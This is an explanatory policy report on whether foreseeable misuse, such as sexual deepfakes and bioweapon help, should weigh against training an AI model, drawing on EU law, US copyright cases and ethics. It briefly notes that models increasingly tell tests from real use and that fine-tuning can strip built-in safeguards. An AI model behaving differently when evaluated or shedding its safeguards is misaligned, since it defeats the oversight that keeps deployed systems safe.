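# Should Expected Misuse Count Against Training an AI Model?

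## The question and what a decision to train involves

A general-purpose AI model is software that has learned patterns from very large amounts of data and can do many kinds of work, from writing code to producing images. The companies that build such models can often foresee that some people will use them to defraud, harass or injure others. Whether that expectation should count against training a model is an open question in AI governance. It may be a reason not to train the model at all, or it may matter only when deciding who gets access to the finished model or what filters and checks to put around it. Responsibility may also rest solely with the person who does the harm.

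Expected misuse can count against training a model without ruling it out. Engineers expect crashes on a new road, and those crashes count against building it, but towns still build roads. Similarly, someone can believe that expected misuse counts against training and still approve nearly every training run. The dispute is over whether expected misuse should count in the decision to train and, if so, how much.

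Downstream misuse means harmful use of a model by someone other than its developer, against the developer's stated purposes. The definition excludes accidents and harm that the product's maker intended, as when a customer undresses a stranger's photograph with an app sold for that purpose. Foreseeable misuse is misuse that a competent developer could expect before acting, whether or not the developer intends it. A competent developer could often expect more misuse than a given firm has written down. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that most organisations do not systematically list misuse scenarios. They also report that methods for anticipating misuse remain immature for the most capable ("frontier") models, whose abilities depend on how people prompt them and what tools they attach.

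### From raw data to users

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes model development as a series of stages that overlap and repeat. Developers first gather text, images and other material from across the internet, then clean and filter it. They can leave material out at this stage, including examples that contain dangerous knowledge. A data protection authority can object if the collection contains personal data that the developer had no right to use.

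Pre-training comes next. The model processes billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm corrects its mistakes by adjusting the strengths of its internal connections, called weights. This produces a base model that has broad knowledge but still needs refining. The process takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Whoever controls the budget can refuse before the run starts. Refusing then saves the most money, but it is also when they know least about what the model will be able to do, because new capabilities sometimes emerge unpredictably.

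In post-training, or fine-tuning, developers refine the base model by training it further on chosen examples, rewarding good outputs and penalising bad ones. They alternate this with tests until the model meets their specifications, and a firm that dislikes the test results can stop at this stage. That choice matters more than it once did, since a growing share of recent improvement has come from post-training. However, test results before deployment do not reliably predict risk in the world, and Bengio and colleagues note that models now more often distinguish tests from real use.

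Engineers then connect the model to a chat interface, web access and filters. The firm may use the resulting system internally before any outsider sees it. Since the public knows little about such use, only people inside the firm can refuse to go ahead at this point, unless a law or contract gives someone else a say. The firm then releases the system and, while people use it, can watch for abuse and make changes. If the firm hosts the model itself, it can still refuse a single request, close an account or withdraw the whole service, but it cannot recall weights it has published.

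In this report, the "training decision" is the choice to start or continue producing a model, and the "release decision" is the choice to give outsiders access to it, through a hosted service or by publishing the weights. The training decision is a series of choices, from the first data collection to the last round of fine-tuning, and the developer knows more at each one. The original developer may not make all of these choices, because anyone who downloads published weights can train the model further. Some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples that a stronger model produced.

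Regulators sometimes use broader categories. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, calls every stage before deployment "development", as the law firm CMS explains in *EDPB Opinion 28/2024*. That category includes both a firm that has not yet collected any training data and a firm that is looking at an alarming test result. The EDPB says in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that even early in development, some of the context of deployment should already be clear, such as whether the developer means to sell or distribute the model.

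### A firm with two release plans

Suppose a firm, Tarn, plans to train a general model that is unusually good at biology and at producing images. Tarn expects it to help biologists search the literature faster, analyse data and troubleshoot experiments. Tarn also expects teachers, doctors and designers to find uses for the model.

Tarn has two release plans. Under the first, it hosts the model and customers use it through a website or programming interface. The weights stay on Tarn's machines, so Tarn can apply deployment controls, which are measures that operate once a model is in use, such as filters, monitoring, user checks and terms of use. Under the second, Tarn publishes an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. This would most benefit researchers and small companies that cannot afford to train such a model themselves. But Tarn could not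 see how they used it, and users could more easily remove the safeguards.

Tarn can foresee two misuses. The more common is the sexual deepfake, a realistic fake image of a real person in a sexual scene, shown without that person's consent. In September 2026 the New York District Attorney, Alvin Bragg, announced the seizure of 12 websites that carried such images of about 1,200 people, according to gen-ai.news' *New York Seizes 12 Celebrity Deepfake Websites* (2026). Bengio and colleagues regard this harm as well documented, although there is still little systematic data on how common or severe it is.

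The rarer misuse is using a model to help build a biological weapon. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices do this. It is hard to assess how far practical obstacles, such as getting materials, would still stop a novice.

Tarn can check an estimate of common misuse much sooner than an estimate of rare catastrophe. To use invented numbers, suppose its service draws 20 million users and one in 10,000 of them makes a deepfake of one real person. The model then has about 2,000 victims, and Tarn will soon learn whether that guess was right. Now suppose there is a one in 100,000 chance each year that the model enables an attack that kills a million people. The expected number of deaths is ten a year, but in almost every year the actual number is zero. If the true chance were one in 1,000, the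 expected number would be a thousand a year. Several years without an attack would be likely in either case, so they would give Tarn little evidence about which estimate was right.

### Four positions

On the training view, Tarn must weigh expected misuse before it starts the training run and again at each point where it could stop. If Tarn doesn't train the model, nobody can steal, leak or hastily release it. Some of what makes a model dangerous also comes from its training data.

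Under the release view, Tarn can decide to train the model without weighing misuse by outsiders, because they can't use the model to do harm until they have access to it. Tarn will also know far more about the model's biology skills once it has trained the model and can test them. The firm then weighs misuse when it decides whether to give outsiders access, and may choose to host the model instead of publishing it, or to keep it in house.

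On the controls view, expected misuse is never in itself a reason against training or releasing a model. It determines only which safeguards Tarn must put around the model: which requests to block, whose identity to check, and what to log. This view works well for the hosted plan but is harder to defend for downloadable weights, because Tarn keeps few controls after publishing them. Someone who holds the view must then either accept a release with hardly any safeguards or concede that misuse can sometimes count against releasing, which is the release view.

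Finally, the misuser view holds the person who does the harm wholly responsible. On this view, Tarn made a tool with many good uses, somebody else chose to humiliate a classmate with it, and the law should pursue the person who misused it. Bragg's seizures fit this pattern because his office acted against sites that hosted the images, not against whoever built the image models. The view works best where offenders are numerous, traceable and open to punishment. It works less well for a biological attack, because prosecuting the attacker afterward can't help the people who died.

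Lawmakers are already choosing between these positions. Minnesota passed a law against apps and websites that let users generate non-consensual sexualised images, which moves responsibility from the user to the provider of the tool. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued the state over the law, according to TechSpot's *Elon Musk's xAI sues Minnesota over law banning nudify apps* (2026). A judge ruled against xAI in September 2026. Mike Masnick of Techdirt thinks it was awful that people used Grok to undress others, but he objects that the law is too broad. Its definition of intimate parts includes the inner thigh, and he reads the law as applying even to consensual images. A rule aimed at the tool has to define in advance what the tool may not do, and a poor definition prohibits harmless uses as well as abuse.

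The positions differ on how early in the process expected misuse should count, but each is compatible with safeguards at later stages. Someone who thinks misuse should count against training will normally also want release checks, filters and prosecutions. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes developers who combine safeguards across training, deployment and later monitoring, so that the failure of one does less damage.

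### What "legitimate" can mean

People who ask whether Tarn may legitimately train its model may be asking whether the law allows it, whether it is morally permissible, or whether the right body approved it by a proper procedure. The answers can differ. In a July 2026 policy on high-risk biological research, the United States Government (2026) declared that some work should not go ahead anywhere, under any circumstances, because its potential benefits do not outweigh its risks. Yet the policy's prohibitions apply only to federal funding, and the government acknowledges in a footnote that stopping all such work would take further legislation. A privately funded laboratory could therefore do such work without breaking any rule in the policy. A review board can also follow every step of a procedure and still misjudge the danger, and if the developer appointed the board, its approval may convince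 nobody outside the firm.

European data protection law gives "legitimate" a narrower, technical sense. For the EDPB, an interest is legitimate if it is lawful, clearly and precisely stated, and real rather than speculative. Tarn's wish to build and sell a chatbot could easily pass that test, but this is only the first of three conditions for using people's data.

Whether expected misuse should count against training is fundamentally a moral question. Laws and review procedures show how institutions have answered similar questions, but they also reflect factors that have little to do with morality, such as which activities a government funds.

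### Three families of rules

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects data subjects, the people whose personal data someone else is using. It applies to AI training because text and images from the web contain a lot of such data. Article 6(1)(f), the legitimate interests ground, allows an organization to use personal data without consent if it has a legitimate interest, it needs the data to pursue that interest, and the data subjects' interests or rights do not override it. The last condition is a balancing test, which permits an activity only if its harms to others do not outweigh its benefits or the interests behind it. Britain has kept the same rule. Its regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, raised the issue of misuse in its *Generative AI first call for evidence*, asking how a developer who does not know a model's future uses can ensure that those uses will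 respect people's rights.

To prevent a catastrophe that starts in a laboratory, governments review dual-use research, meaning research done for good ends whose results could also cause serious harm. Under the American policy of July 2026, scientists and their institutions must assess risks and benefits before a federal agency pays for work that might make a pathogen more dangerous. The ban mostly doesn't cover purely computational research, including the development of models, so these reviews matter to Tarn chiefly as an example of deciding before the work begins.

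A frontier safety framework is an AI company's published set of rules linking dangerous model capabilities to required safeguards and to decisions to proceed or stop. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by the evaluation group METR, counts twelve companies with one and traces the practice to September 2023. The companies wrote these frameworks to keep severe risks from their most advanced models at an acceptable level. The frameworks most often cover biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research, so Tarn's biology problem is a central case for them, but they mostly don't cover its deepfake problem.

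Most of the frameworks rely on capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability that require stronger safeguards or a halt. Some thresholds refer to marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what people could already do without it. OpenAI's framework, as *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* quotes it, has two levels. A model with "High" capability needs strong safeguards against misuse before deployment, along with security controls during development. A model that reaches "Critical" capability needs safeguards even during development, whether or not the company plans to deploy it.

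## When a maker answers for what others do

Any rule that makes Tarn weigh misuse assumes that a company can share responsibility for what strangers do with its product. People who hold the misuser view deny this, or think the company's share is too small to matter. Most of their arguments, and the replies to them, are much older than AI.

### The case for blaming only the misuser

In *Causation in the Law* (1959), the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré tried to describe how lawyers and ordinary people decide who caused a harm. In one example, a man throws a lighted cigarette into bracken, which catches fire. Just as the flames are about to die out, a second man, acting independently, pours petrol on them. Most people would say the second man caused the fire that follows, although it would not have happened without the cigarette. Hart and Honoré concluded that a free, deliberate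 and informed act intended to bring about a harm normally breaks the causal link between that harm and what other people did earlier.

A Tarn customer who makes a sexual deepfake of a colleague fits this description. He knows what he is doing, nobody is forcing him, and the image is what he wants. The same is true of someone who builds a biological weapon with the model's help. On this account, Tarn supplied one of the conditions for the harm, as the first man did with his cigarette, but did not cause it.

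Hart and Honoré recognised that people can also be liable for giving others an opportunity to do harm. In *Stansbie v Troman*, an English case of 1948, a decorator working alone in a client's house went out to buy wallpaper and left the front door unlocked. A thief walked in and stole jewellery. The thief acted freely, but the court still made the decorator pay, because the reason for locking the door was to keep thieves out. A deliberate crime therefore does not excuse someone who had a duty to guard against it. The dispute is over whether Tarn has such a duty, which an account of causation can't decide.

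Their account is also about assigning blame for harm that has already happened, whereas Tarn is deciding what to do next. If Tarn expects its service to lead to 2,000 victims, that number stays the same whoever is to blame. A firm could believe, without contradiction, that only its customers will do wrong and that the number of victims is still a reason to build something else.

The second argument is that tools are neutral. A kitchen knife can cut bread or kill someone, and its maker has no part in that choice. This is plausible for knives because a blade that cuts meat will also cut people, and their makers can't do much about that. Tarn's biology problem is similar, since the skill that helps a vaccine researcher work out why an experiment failed could help someone making a weapon do the same. The deepfake problem is different because Tarn decides whether its training data include pornography,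 whether its service accepts photographs of real people, and whether it will undress them on request. Teachers, doctors and designers lose almost nothing if it refuses. When a maker could easily remove a harmful use and keep the good ones, the harmful use is there partly because the maker left it in.

The third argument is about fairness to lawful users. If one Tarn user in 10,000 makes deepfakes, never training the model would deprive 9,999 people of something useful for every abuser it stopped. That is a strong reason not to cancel the model over deepfakes, but it doesn't justify leaving misuse out of the decision, because anyone who compares the users' loss with the victims' suffering is already weighing misuse.

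On a stricter version of the argument, which avoids this reply, innocent people should never lose out because of other people's crimes, however the numbers compare. This has some force against a law that takes away things people already own. It has much less force against a firm's decision not to build something, since nobody has a right to Tarn's model. The principle also applies to the people in the deepfakes, who are innocent and are harmed by other people's crimes.

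### The case for counting what others will do

Suppose a customer tells a shopkeeper that he is going to kill his wife and asks for a knife. Almost everyone would think it wrong to sell him one, even though the shopkeeper doesn't want her dead and the customer would be acting freely. So a supplier can do wrong by knowingly providing the means for someone else's crime. Yet the company that made the knife also knows that a few people will use its knives to kill, and hardly anyone blames the company for making them.

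One explanation is that the shopkeeper knows who the killer is and the company doesn't. This knowledge matters mainly because it lets the shopkeeper refuse one sale while hardly affecting anyone else, whereas the company could only avoid helping killers by making no knives. If this is right, a supplier's responsibility depends a great deal on how easily it can withhold help from wrongdoers alone.

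When Tarn decides to train its model, it is in the knife company's position. It expects some customers to make deepfakes but doesn't know which ones. Under the hosted plan, that changes when someone uploads a stranger's photograph and asks the service to undress her. Tarn's software can recognise that request, and refusing it would not harm any lawful user. Tarn would also be doing more than the shopkeeper, because its own machines would make the picture.

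Biology requests are harder to sort. An attacker may ask the same question as a graduate student, and if Tarn refuses both, the student loses help. So for this kind of misuse, Tarn is closer to the knife company, even as a host.

If Tarn publishes the weights instead, it will never see these requests. If only specific knowledge mattered, Tarn could reduce its responsibility by choosing the plan under which it knows least, even though that plan probably leads to more misuse. It would be odd to reward this. Tarn can foresee its ignorance when it chooses between the plans, so expected misuse should count by then at the latest.

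The doctrine of double effect offers a more systematic way to judge harm that someone foresees but does not intend. It goes back to Thomas Aquinas, who argued that a person may kill an attacker in self-defence if he means only to save his own life and uses no more force than he needs. Later Catholic thinkers turned this into four conditions. The act must be good or neutral in itself, the agent must intend only the good effect, the bad effect must not be the means to the good one, and there must be a proportionately serious reason for allowing the bad effect. A common example is a bomber pilot who destroys a munitions factory knowing that some people living nearby will die. Defenders of the doctrine think this can be permissible, but only if destroying the factory matters enough to the war to justify the deaths.

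Tarn seems to meet the first two conditions, since training a model is not wrong in itself and Tarn wants to help scientists and designers. It meets the third as long as its plans do not depend on abuse. A firm would fail the third if it kept its filters weak because deepfake makers buy a lot of subscriptions, since abuse would then be one of its ways of making money.

The fourth condition requires Tarn to weigh the harm to 2,000 deepfake victims against the benefit to 20 million people, and it may well conclude that the benefit is large enough. It must still consider whether it could achieve the same benefit with fewer victims. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), the political philosopher Michael Walzer argued that soldiers must also try to reduce the harm they foresee to civilians, even at some sacrifice to themselves. By this standard, Tarn must pay for good filters even if the model would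 do more good than harm without them. For biological attacks, the comparison depends almost entirely on the estimated probability, which the doctrine offers no way to determine. A one in 100,000 yearly chance of a million deaths might be acceptable in return for faster medical research, but a one in 1,000 chance probably isn't.

Double effect also fits Tarn's case poorly, because the pilot's own bombs kill the neighbours, whereas Tarn's customers would have to choose to do harm. Catholic moralists developed a separate doctrine of cooperation for such cases. Someone who shares the wrongdoer's aim cooperates "formally", which is always wrong. Someone who only provides help cooperates "materially", which is permissible with a good enough reason. The more closely the help is tied to the wrong, and the harder the wrong would be to commit without it, the better the reason must be. By that standard,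 the customers' free choice makes the harm count less against Tarn, but it still counts. Some philosophers reject double effect altogether. T. M. Scanlon argued in *Moral Dimensions* (2008) that an agent's intentions do not usually determine whether an act is permissible. That criticism doesn't help Tarn, because if good intentions matter less, the harm it can foresee matters more.

None of this yet shows that misuse should count against training, because the next free choice after training is Tarn's own decision about release. A firm that is sure it will decide well later can train now and rely on its own restraint. But restraint will not stop a thief from stealing the weights, and it may be harder once the firm has spent hundreds of millions of dollars. How much misuse should count against training therefore depends partly on how far the firm can trust its security and its own later decisions.

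Seumas Miller and Michael Selgelid examined a similar problem in *Ethical and Philosophical Consideration of the Dual-Use Dilemma in the Biological Sciences* (2007). The researcher typically wants only to do good, and the dilemma arises because others might, for instance, steal a dangerous pathogen or use published results to make one. Miller and Selgelid do not think that the scientist's good intentions or the attacker's free choice ends the scientist's responsibility. They consider whether some kinds of research are impermissible and whether scientists should sometimes restrict the spread of their results. These questions correspond to Tarn's decisions to train and to release.

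The comparison supports counting misuse early when a project is likely to produce a dangerous result. An experiment to find out whether a virus can become more contagious is such a project, and so is training a model specifically to design such viruses. Tarn's general model fits the comparison less well, because the dangerous skill is one of thousands and Tarn could perhaps leave it out and keep most of the others. Miller and Selgelid's reasoning may therefore be a stronger argument against including certain data than against training the model at all. Tarn might add that someone else will build the same model anyway. That affects how much harm Tarn would prevent by holding back, but Tarn would still have to count the harm to make this argument.

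### Purpose, knowledge and power to prevent in three copyright cases

In three well-known copyright cases, about a generation apart, the US Supreme Court has decided when the maker of a useful product must pay for what its customers do with it. The decisions depended on whether the company wanted the misuse, what it knew, and whether it could have stopped it.

In *Sony v. Universal* (1984), film studios sued Sony over the Betamax video recorder, which some people used to copy films and programmes illegally. The Court ruled for Sony by five votes to four. Sony knew generally that some buyers would break the law, but the majority held that this did not make it liable, because the recorder was capable of substantial lawful uses. Most owners recorded programmes to watch them later, which the Court regarded as fair use. Sony also had no continuing contact with its buyers, so it could not supervise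 them. Tarn would be in much the same position after publishing its weights.

*MGM v. Grokster* (2005) concerned two companies that gave away file-sharing software. The software had lawful uses, but the companies had courted former users of Napster, a service notorious for illegal music copying, and their advertising income rose as more people used the software. The Court ruled unanimously that a company is liable if it distributes a product with the aim of promoting infringement and shows that aim by what it says or does. Neither company had tried to filter out copyrighted files, which the Court treated as further evidence of their aim. But it added in a footnote that failing to prevent infringement would not be enough for liability by itself if the product had substantial lawful uses.

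Cox, the internet provider in *Cox v. Sony* (2026), knew far more about individual offenders. Some of its subscribers shared music illegally. Harness IP's *The Supreme Court Narrows Contributory Copyright Liability for ISPs* (2026) explains that Sony and other music companies relied on more than 163,000 infringement notices from a monitoring firm. The music companies argued that Cox kept repeat offenders online for their subscription fees while it cut off customers who didn't pay. A jury agreed and awarded them $1 billion.

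On March 25, 2026, the Supreme Court unanimously ruled for Cox. According to Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers' Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement*, the Court held that a provider is liable for contributing to a user's infringement "only if it intended that the provided service be used for infringement". The copyright owner must show that the provider encouraged infringement or sold a service tailored to it. Cox had done neither, since internet access has substantial lawful uses, as the Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* notes. Morgan Lewis' *SCOTUS Limits Contributory Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) says the ruling upended decades of lower-court decisions that had treated knowledge of infringement as enough for liability. Justice Sotomayor wrote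 separately and, according to AIPLA's *Supreme Court Issues Unanimous Decision in Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music* (2026), would have kept a broader rule covering companies that contribute materially to infringement.

After *Cox*, purpose matters most in this area of American law, and knowledge counts for little without it. The power to prevent infringement matters mainly under a separate rule, vicarious liability, which applies when a company can supervise the infringer and profits directly from the infringement. The jury also found Cox vicariously liable, but an appeals court reversed that part of the verdict. If the same approach governed deepfakes, Tarn would owe victims nothing as long as it never encouraged abuse, while the seller of an app for undressing strangers would be liable. That approach probably should not govern deepfakes, because Cox only carried files that its subscribers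 already had, whereas Tarn's service would produce the harmful image.

These cases also concern who pays after someone has broken the law, not whether a company may go ahead in the first place. The Court found that Sony owed the studios nothing, but it did not find that selling recorders was wise or that lawmakers had to allow every kind of recorder. In 1992 Congress required makers of digital audio recorders to build in a system that limited repeated copying. This was a condition of selling the device, and it applied even to a maker who had only lawful customers in mind.

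Liability can still influence decisions in advance, since a firm that expects to pay damages will take more care. This works best when victims can identify the harm, trace it to the company and collect the money. Record companies can do all of that, but victims of deepfakes may never learn which model someone used. And no AI company could come close to paying for the damage from an attack that killed a million people, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to prevent such an attack. A legislature worried about attacks on that scale has grounds to set conditions beforehand, even if it agrees with the rule in *Cox*.

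### The European ban on systems that make sexual deepfakes

The European Union has now set such a condition for one kind of misuse. On December 29, 2025, the social network X began letting users ask xAI's chatbot Grok to alter photographs of real people. Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images* reports that people used the feature to undress the subjects, put them in bikinis or pose them sexually. The feature was open to everyone until January 9, when it was limited to paying users, and further technical restrictions on undressing people followed on January 14.

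The New York Times (2026) counted more than 4.4 million images from Grok in nine days and conservatively estimated that at least 1.8 million were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated just over three million sexualised images of men, women and children over 11 days. Its estimate came from a sample of 20,000 images, 12,995 of which were classed as sexualised by an AI-assisted analysis, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. The two estimates are compatible, since the higher one covers more kinds of people and a slightly longer period. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more.

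The episode is hard to reconcile with the idea that tools are neutral. People could fake nude photographs long before Grok, but a free, simple feature on a large social network led to millions of sexualised images within days. It also shows that controls added after release can come too late or leave gaps. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d'héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reports that in June 2026, five months after the restrictions, Wired found dozens of non-consensual sexual deepfakes still available on Grok's website. Guides to getting round the restrictions were also circulating openly.

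When the scandal broke, the EU was already revising the AI Act, its main law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission had proposed a set of simplifications on November 19, 2025, according to SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). During the negotiations, Parliament and the member states agreed to add a ban on systems that make sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material. The European Parliament's press release *AI Act* (2026) records Parliament's final approval in June, by 423 votes to 57 with 174 abstentions. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* dates the amendment's entry into force to July 27, 2026, but the ban has applied only since December 2.

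The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) adds two points to the list of prohibited practices in Article 5 of the AI Act. Point (ba) concerns systems that generate or manipulate realistic images, videos or audio of "an identifiable natural person's intimate parts", or of such a person "engaged in sexually explicit activities", without that person's explicit consent. Point (bb) concerns child sexual abuse material. Both bans cover placing a system on the market, putting it into service and using it.

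Under a new paragraph, 1a, a provider (the company that supplies the system) breaks the ban in only two cases. The first is when making the forbidden material is "the intended purpose of the AI system". The second is when the system has no such purpose, but its "design, training, architecture, capabilities or user-facing functionalities" make the material a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome, without requiring significant technical modification", and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate technical safety measures and other safeguards to reliably prevent" that outcome. The provider must take "reasonably foreseeable misuse" into account and correct misuse that it observes or that others report.

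The ban therefore covers general image tools such as Grok as well as apps built for undressing people. Under the second part of the European ban, a provider can be in breach merely for failing to prevent misuse, even if its tool has millions of lawful users. This differs sharply from the American copyright cases. Cox could leave known offenders online without becoming liable for contributing to their infringement, whereas a provider in Europe must act on reports of misuse.

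How much a provider must do depends on what counts as reasonable and adequate safeguards. The European Parliament and Council explain in recital 12 of the preamble, which guides interpretation, that safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood, so a provider doesn't have to guarantee that no deepfake will get through. The ban also covers less than what people complained about in January. It excludes realistic images of partly nude people that reveal no intimate parts and show no sexually explicit activity, so many of the pictures of women in bikinis would probably have been legal under point (ba).

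Users break the ban only if they use a system for the purpose of making the forbidden material. Alexandersson (2026), in *EU reglerar nu vad AI får skapa*, a commentary on a Swedish internet-freedom site, reads the ban as covering private individuals. But the AI Act exempts people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes, so a customer who makes a deepfake of a classmate will usually be liable under criminal law instead. The ban therefore adds a duty for the maker but largely leaves the misuser to other laws.

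Most important for training, the same recital states that the prohibition "should not prevent providers from developing the technical capabilities" of systems that generate or manipulate images. Tarn may therefore train a model that could make sexual deepfakes, and it doesn't break this ban until it puts a system on the market or into service without adequate safeguards. This is close to the release view, but the suggested safeguards include cleaning the data and training the model to refuse, which developers do while making the model. A firm that ignores misuse until the model is finished may have to redo some of the work before it can sell the model in Europe.

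Tarn's plan to publish weights is harder to judge. Article 5 regulates AI systems, and a file of weights is not obviously a system. Alexandersson thinks the ban can cover someone who adapts an open model for undressing people and offers the finished product, but that it is unclear whether it covers publishing the weights alone. Even if Tarn published a complete system with filters, much would depend on whether removing them counts as a "significant technical modification". A regulator could reasonably say that deleting a line of code does not, but Tarn would have a much better defence if the user had to retrain the model on a large collection of pornography. The recital takes into account how a provider distributes its system, including open-source release, when the provider has to correct reported misuse. That makes sense, since Tarn can't repair copies on other people's computers, but it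 also makes the duty to correct weakest where the provider has the least control.

### What "reasonably foreseeable misuse" means

The amendment doesn't define this phrase because Article 3 of the AI Act already does. It means using a system in a way that departs from its intended purpose but may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. The intended purpose is the use the provider has in mind, as described in its instructions, advertising and technical documents.

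The Act's definition of foreseeable misuse differs from harm that a competent developer could expect. A use does not have to be harmful or malicious to count under the Act. A nurse who misunderstands a diagnostic tool designed for adults and uses it on children is misusing it in the Act's sense if the maker could have expected the mistake. The definition also depends on what the provider says its product is for. If a company advertises an app for undressing strangers, someone who uses it that way isn't misusing it, because that is its intended purpose. The ban therefore needs a separate clause for systems built to make the forbidden material.

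The definition is harder to apply to a general-purpose system. If Tarn describes its model as suitable for "any creative task", few uses clearly fall outside the intended purpose. As worded, the ban reduces this problem because it also depends on whether the forbidden image is a foreseeable outcome of the system, however the provider describes it. Tarn could not escape the ban by writing vague instructions or by merely forbidding deepfakes in its terms of use.

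The phrase also has greater consequences in the ban than it had before. Elsewhere in the Act, makers of "high-risk" systems, such as some used in hiring or medicine, must assess and manage the risks of reasonably foreseeable misuse, so it mostly affects the precautions around a product. Under Article 5, a provider that has not prepared for such misuse may be unable to sell the product at all. The fine can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Jarovsky (2026) points out in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that the lower figure applies to small and medium-sized firms. A start-up with a turnover of €10 million would therefore risk at most €700,000.

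Nobody yet knows how strictly regulators will read these words. According to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*, draft guidelines are open for comment until January 8, 2027, and national authorities and the EU's AI Office will enforce the ban. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, objects in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that lawmakers rushed the ban and bypassed the Act's procedure for reviewing prohibited practices. It also notes that companies can still export systems prohibited in the EU. Vergnolle asks whether Europe needs more rules for AI or should enforce those it already has, such as the Digital Services Act, which requires large platforms to reduce the risks they create.

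Those older rules have not stopped the abuse. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and linked 50 members, 46 of them women, to deepfake pornography. That total includes traces such as old search results. They found manipulated images still online for eight members, all women. They criticize the existing rules for applying only after the harm is done and for placing the strongest duties on the largest platforms, when most of the material is on small sites, often outside Europe. They want the new ban to cover the misuse of open-weight models, and they want app stores, payment providers and web hosts to help prevent the abuse. Small offshore sites may be just as hard to reach under the AI Act. On December 3, the day after the ban took effect, nine of the ten most popular undressing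 sites were still accessible in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026).

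## What can be controlled before training, at release and in use

The European ban applies only once Tarn offers a system to others. People who hold the controls view think this is early enough for almost any misuse. A model does nothing until someone runs it, and by then the developer can block requests, the police can investigate and likely victims can protect themselves.

### The argument from context

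The best-known case for this is *AI safety is not a model property*, a March 2024 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They argue that trying to build a model nobody can misuse is like trying to build a computer nobody can misuse. Whether a piece of writing or advice does harm usually depends on what people do with it, and the model doesn't have that information.

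Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is the phishing email, which tempts its reader to open a harmful link or attachment. The email may mention only an urgent deadline and an attached file. The harm comes from the file, which the person requesting the email never has to show the model. A developer could stop the model from writing phishing emails only by stopping it from writing emails at all, which would also block a lot of honest marketing. Narayanan and Kapoor put more trust in email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses, which work whether a person or a model wrote the message.

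They reason the same way about biology. Someone making a biological weapon would mostly ask ordinary laboratory questions, so a model guaranteed never to help would have to refuse all bioengineering questions. Disinformation is even harder to block, because a propagandist can ask for an accurate summary of a news story and add the misleading context afterward.

Narayanan and Kapoor allow a few exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever anyone does with them. Sexual deepfakes of adults fit their general rule, since a model has no information about whether the person in the picture consented. But they think blocking all nude images is worthwhile for a developer, because it restricts honest users much less than blocking all emails would. They also want anyone who hosts a model to monitor and report misuse. A host can look back over hundreds of requests from one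 account, which reveal far more about the customer's purpose than any single request.

The argument has lost some force since 2024. Models now often carry out whole tasks, and a model that writes the email, builds the fake login page and sends the message has information about most of the crime. The biology example also depended on models adding little to what was already on the internet, and by 2025 several developers were no longer sure that was true.

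In a reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, Cullen O'Keefe accepts many of the essay's points but rejects its general rule. He argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it or the setting where people use it. Ziosi and colleagues similarly sort safeguards by whether they act on the training data, the model, the surrounding system or the wider world.

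A bigger difficulty with using the essay to defend the controls view is that defences outside the model are sometimes weak. Narayanan and Kapoor show that developers can't make a model safe by itself, and conclude that society needs good defences elsewhere. Those defences exist for phishing but are much weaker for a new pathogen, since no scanner removes a virus from the air before people breathe it. Where outside defences are poor and nobody can make the model safe, the essay's reasoning gives Tarn more cause to hesitate before training.

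### Theft, publication and the pressure to release

Tarn's filters run on its own computers, so a thief who copies the weights can run the model without the filters. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo and colleagues at the research organisation RAND described 38 ways to attack a company's weights, including bribing staff and tampering with suppliers' equipment. They concluded that companies could not yet reliably protect weights from the most capable states.

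Weights can also leak without a break-in. In February 2023 Meta offered its language model LLaMA only to approved researchers. About a week later someone posted the weights on an internet forum, where anyone could get them.

If Tarn publishes the weights, it gives up control of the model and can't take back downloaded copies if it later discovers a dangerous skill. Anyone with a copy can run it without the filters that sit outside the model. Protections built into the model can also be removed. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that a modest amount of further training consistently undid the protections that earlier researchers had built into finished models. Defences that don't depend on Tarn, such as email scanners, would still work against a stolen or published model, but Tarn's monitoring and account checks would not.

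Money makes it harder to stop after training than before. Suppose training costs Tarn $500 million and it expects to earn $600 million from the model after paying to run it. If it cancels before training, it gives up $100 million of expected profit. Once it has trained the model, the $500 million is gone either way, so withholding the model gives up the full $600 million. If Tarn waits to decide until it can test the model, the same worrying evidence must therefore outweigh six times as much money, even if everyone at Tarn is perfectly rational.

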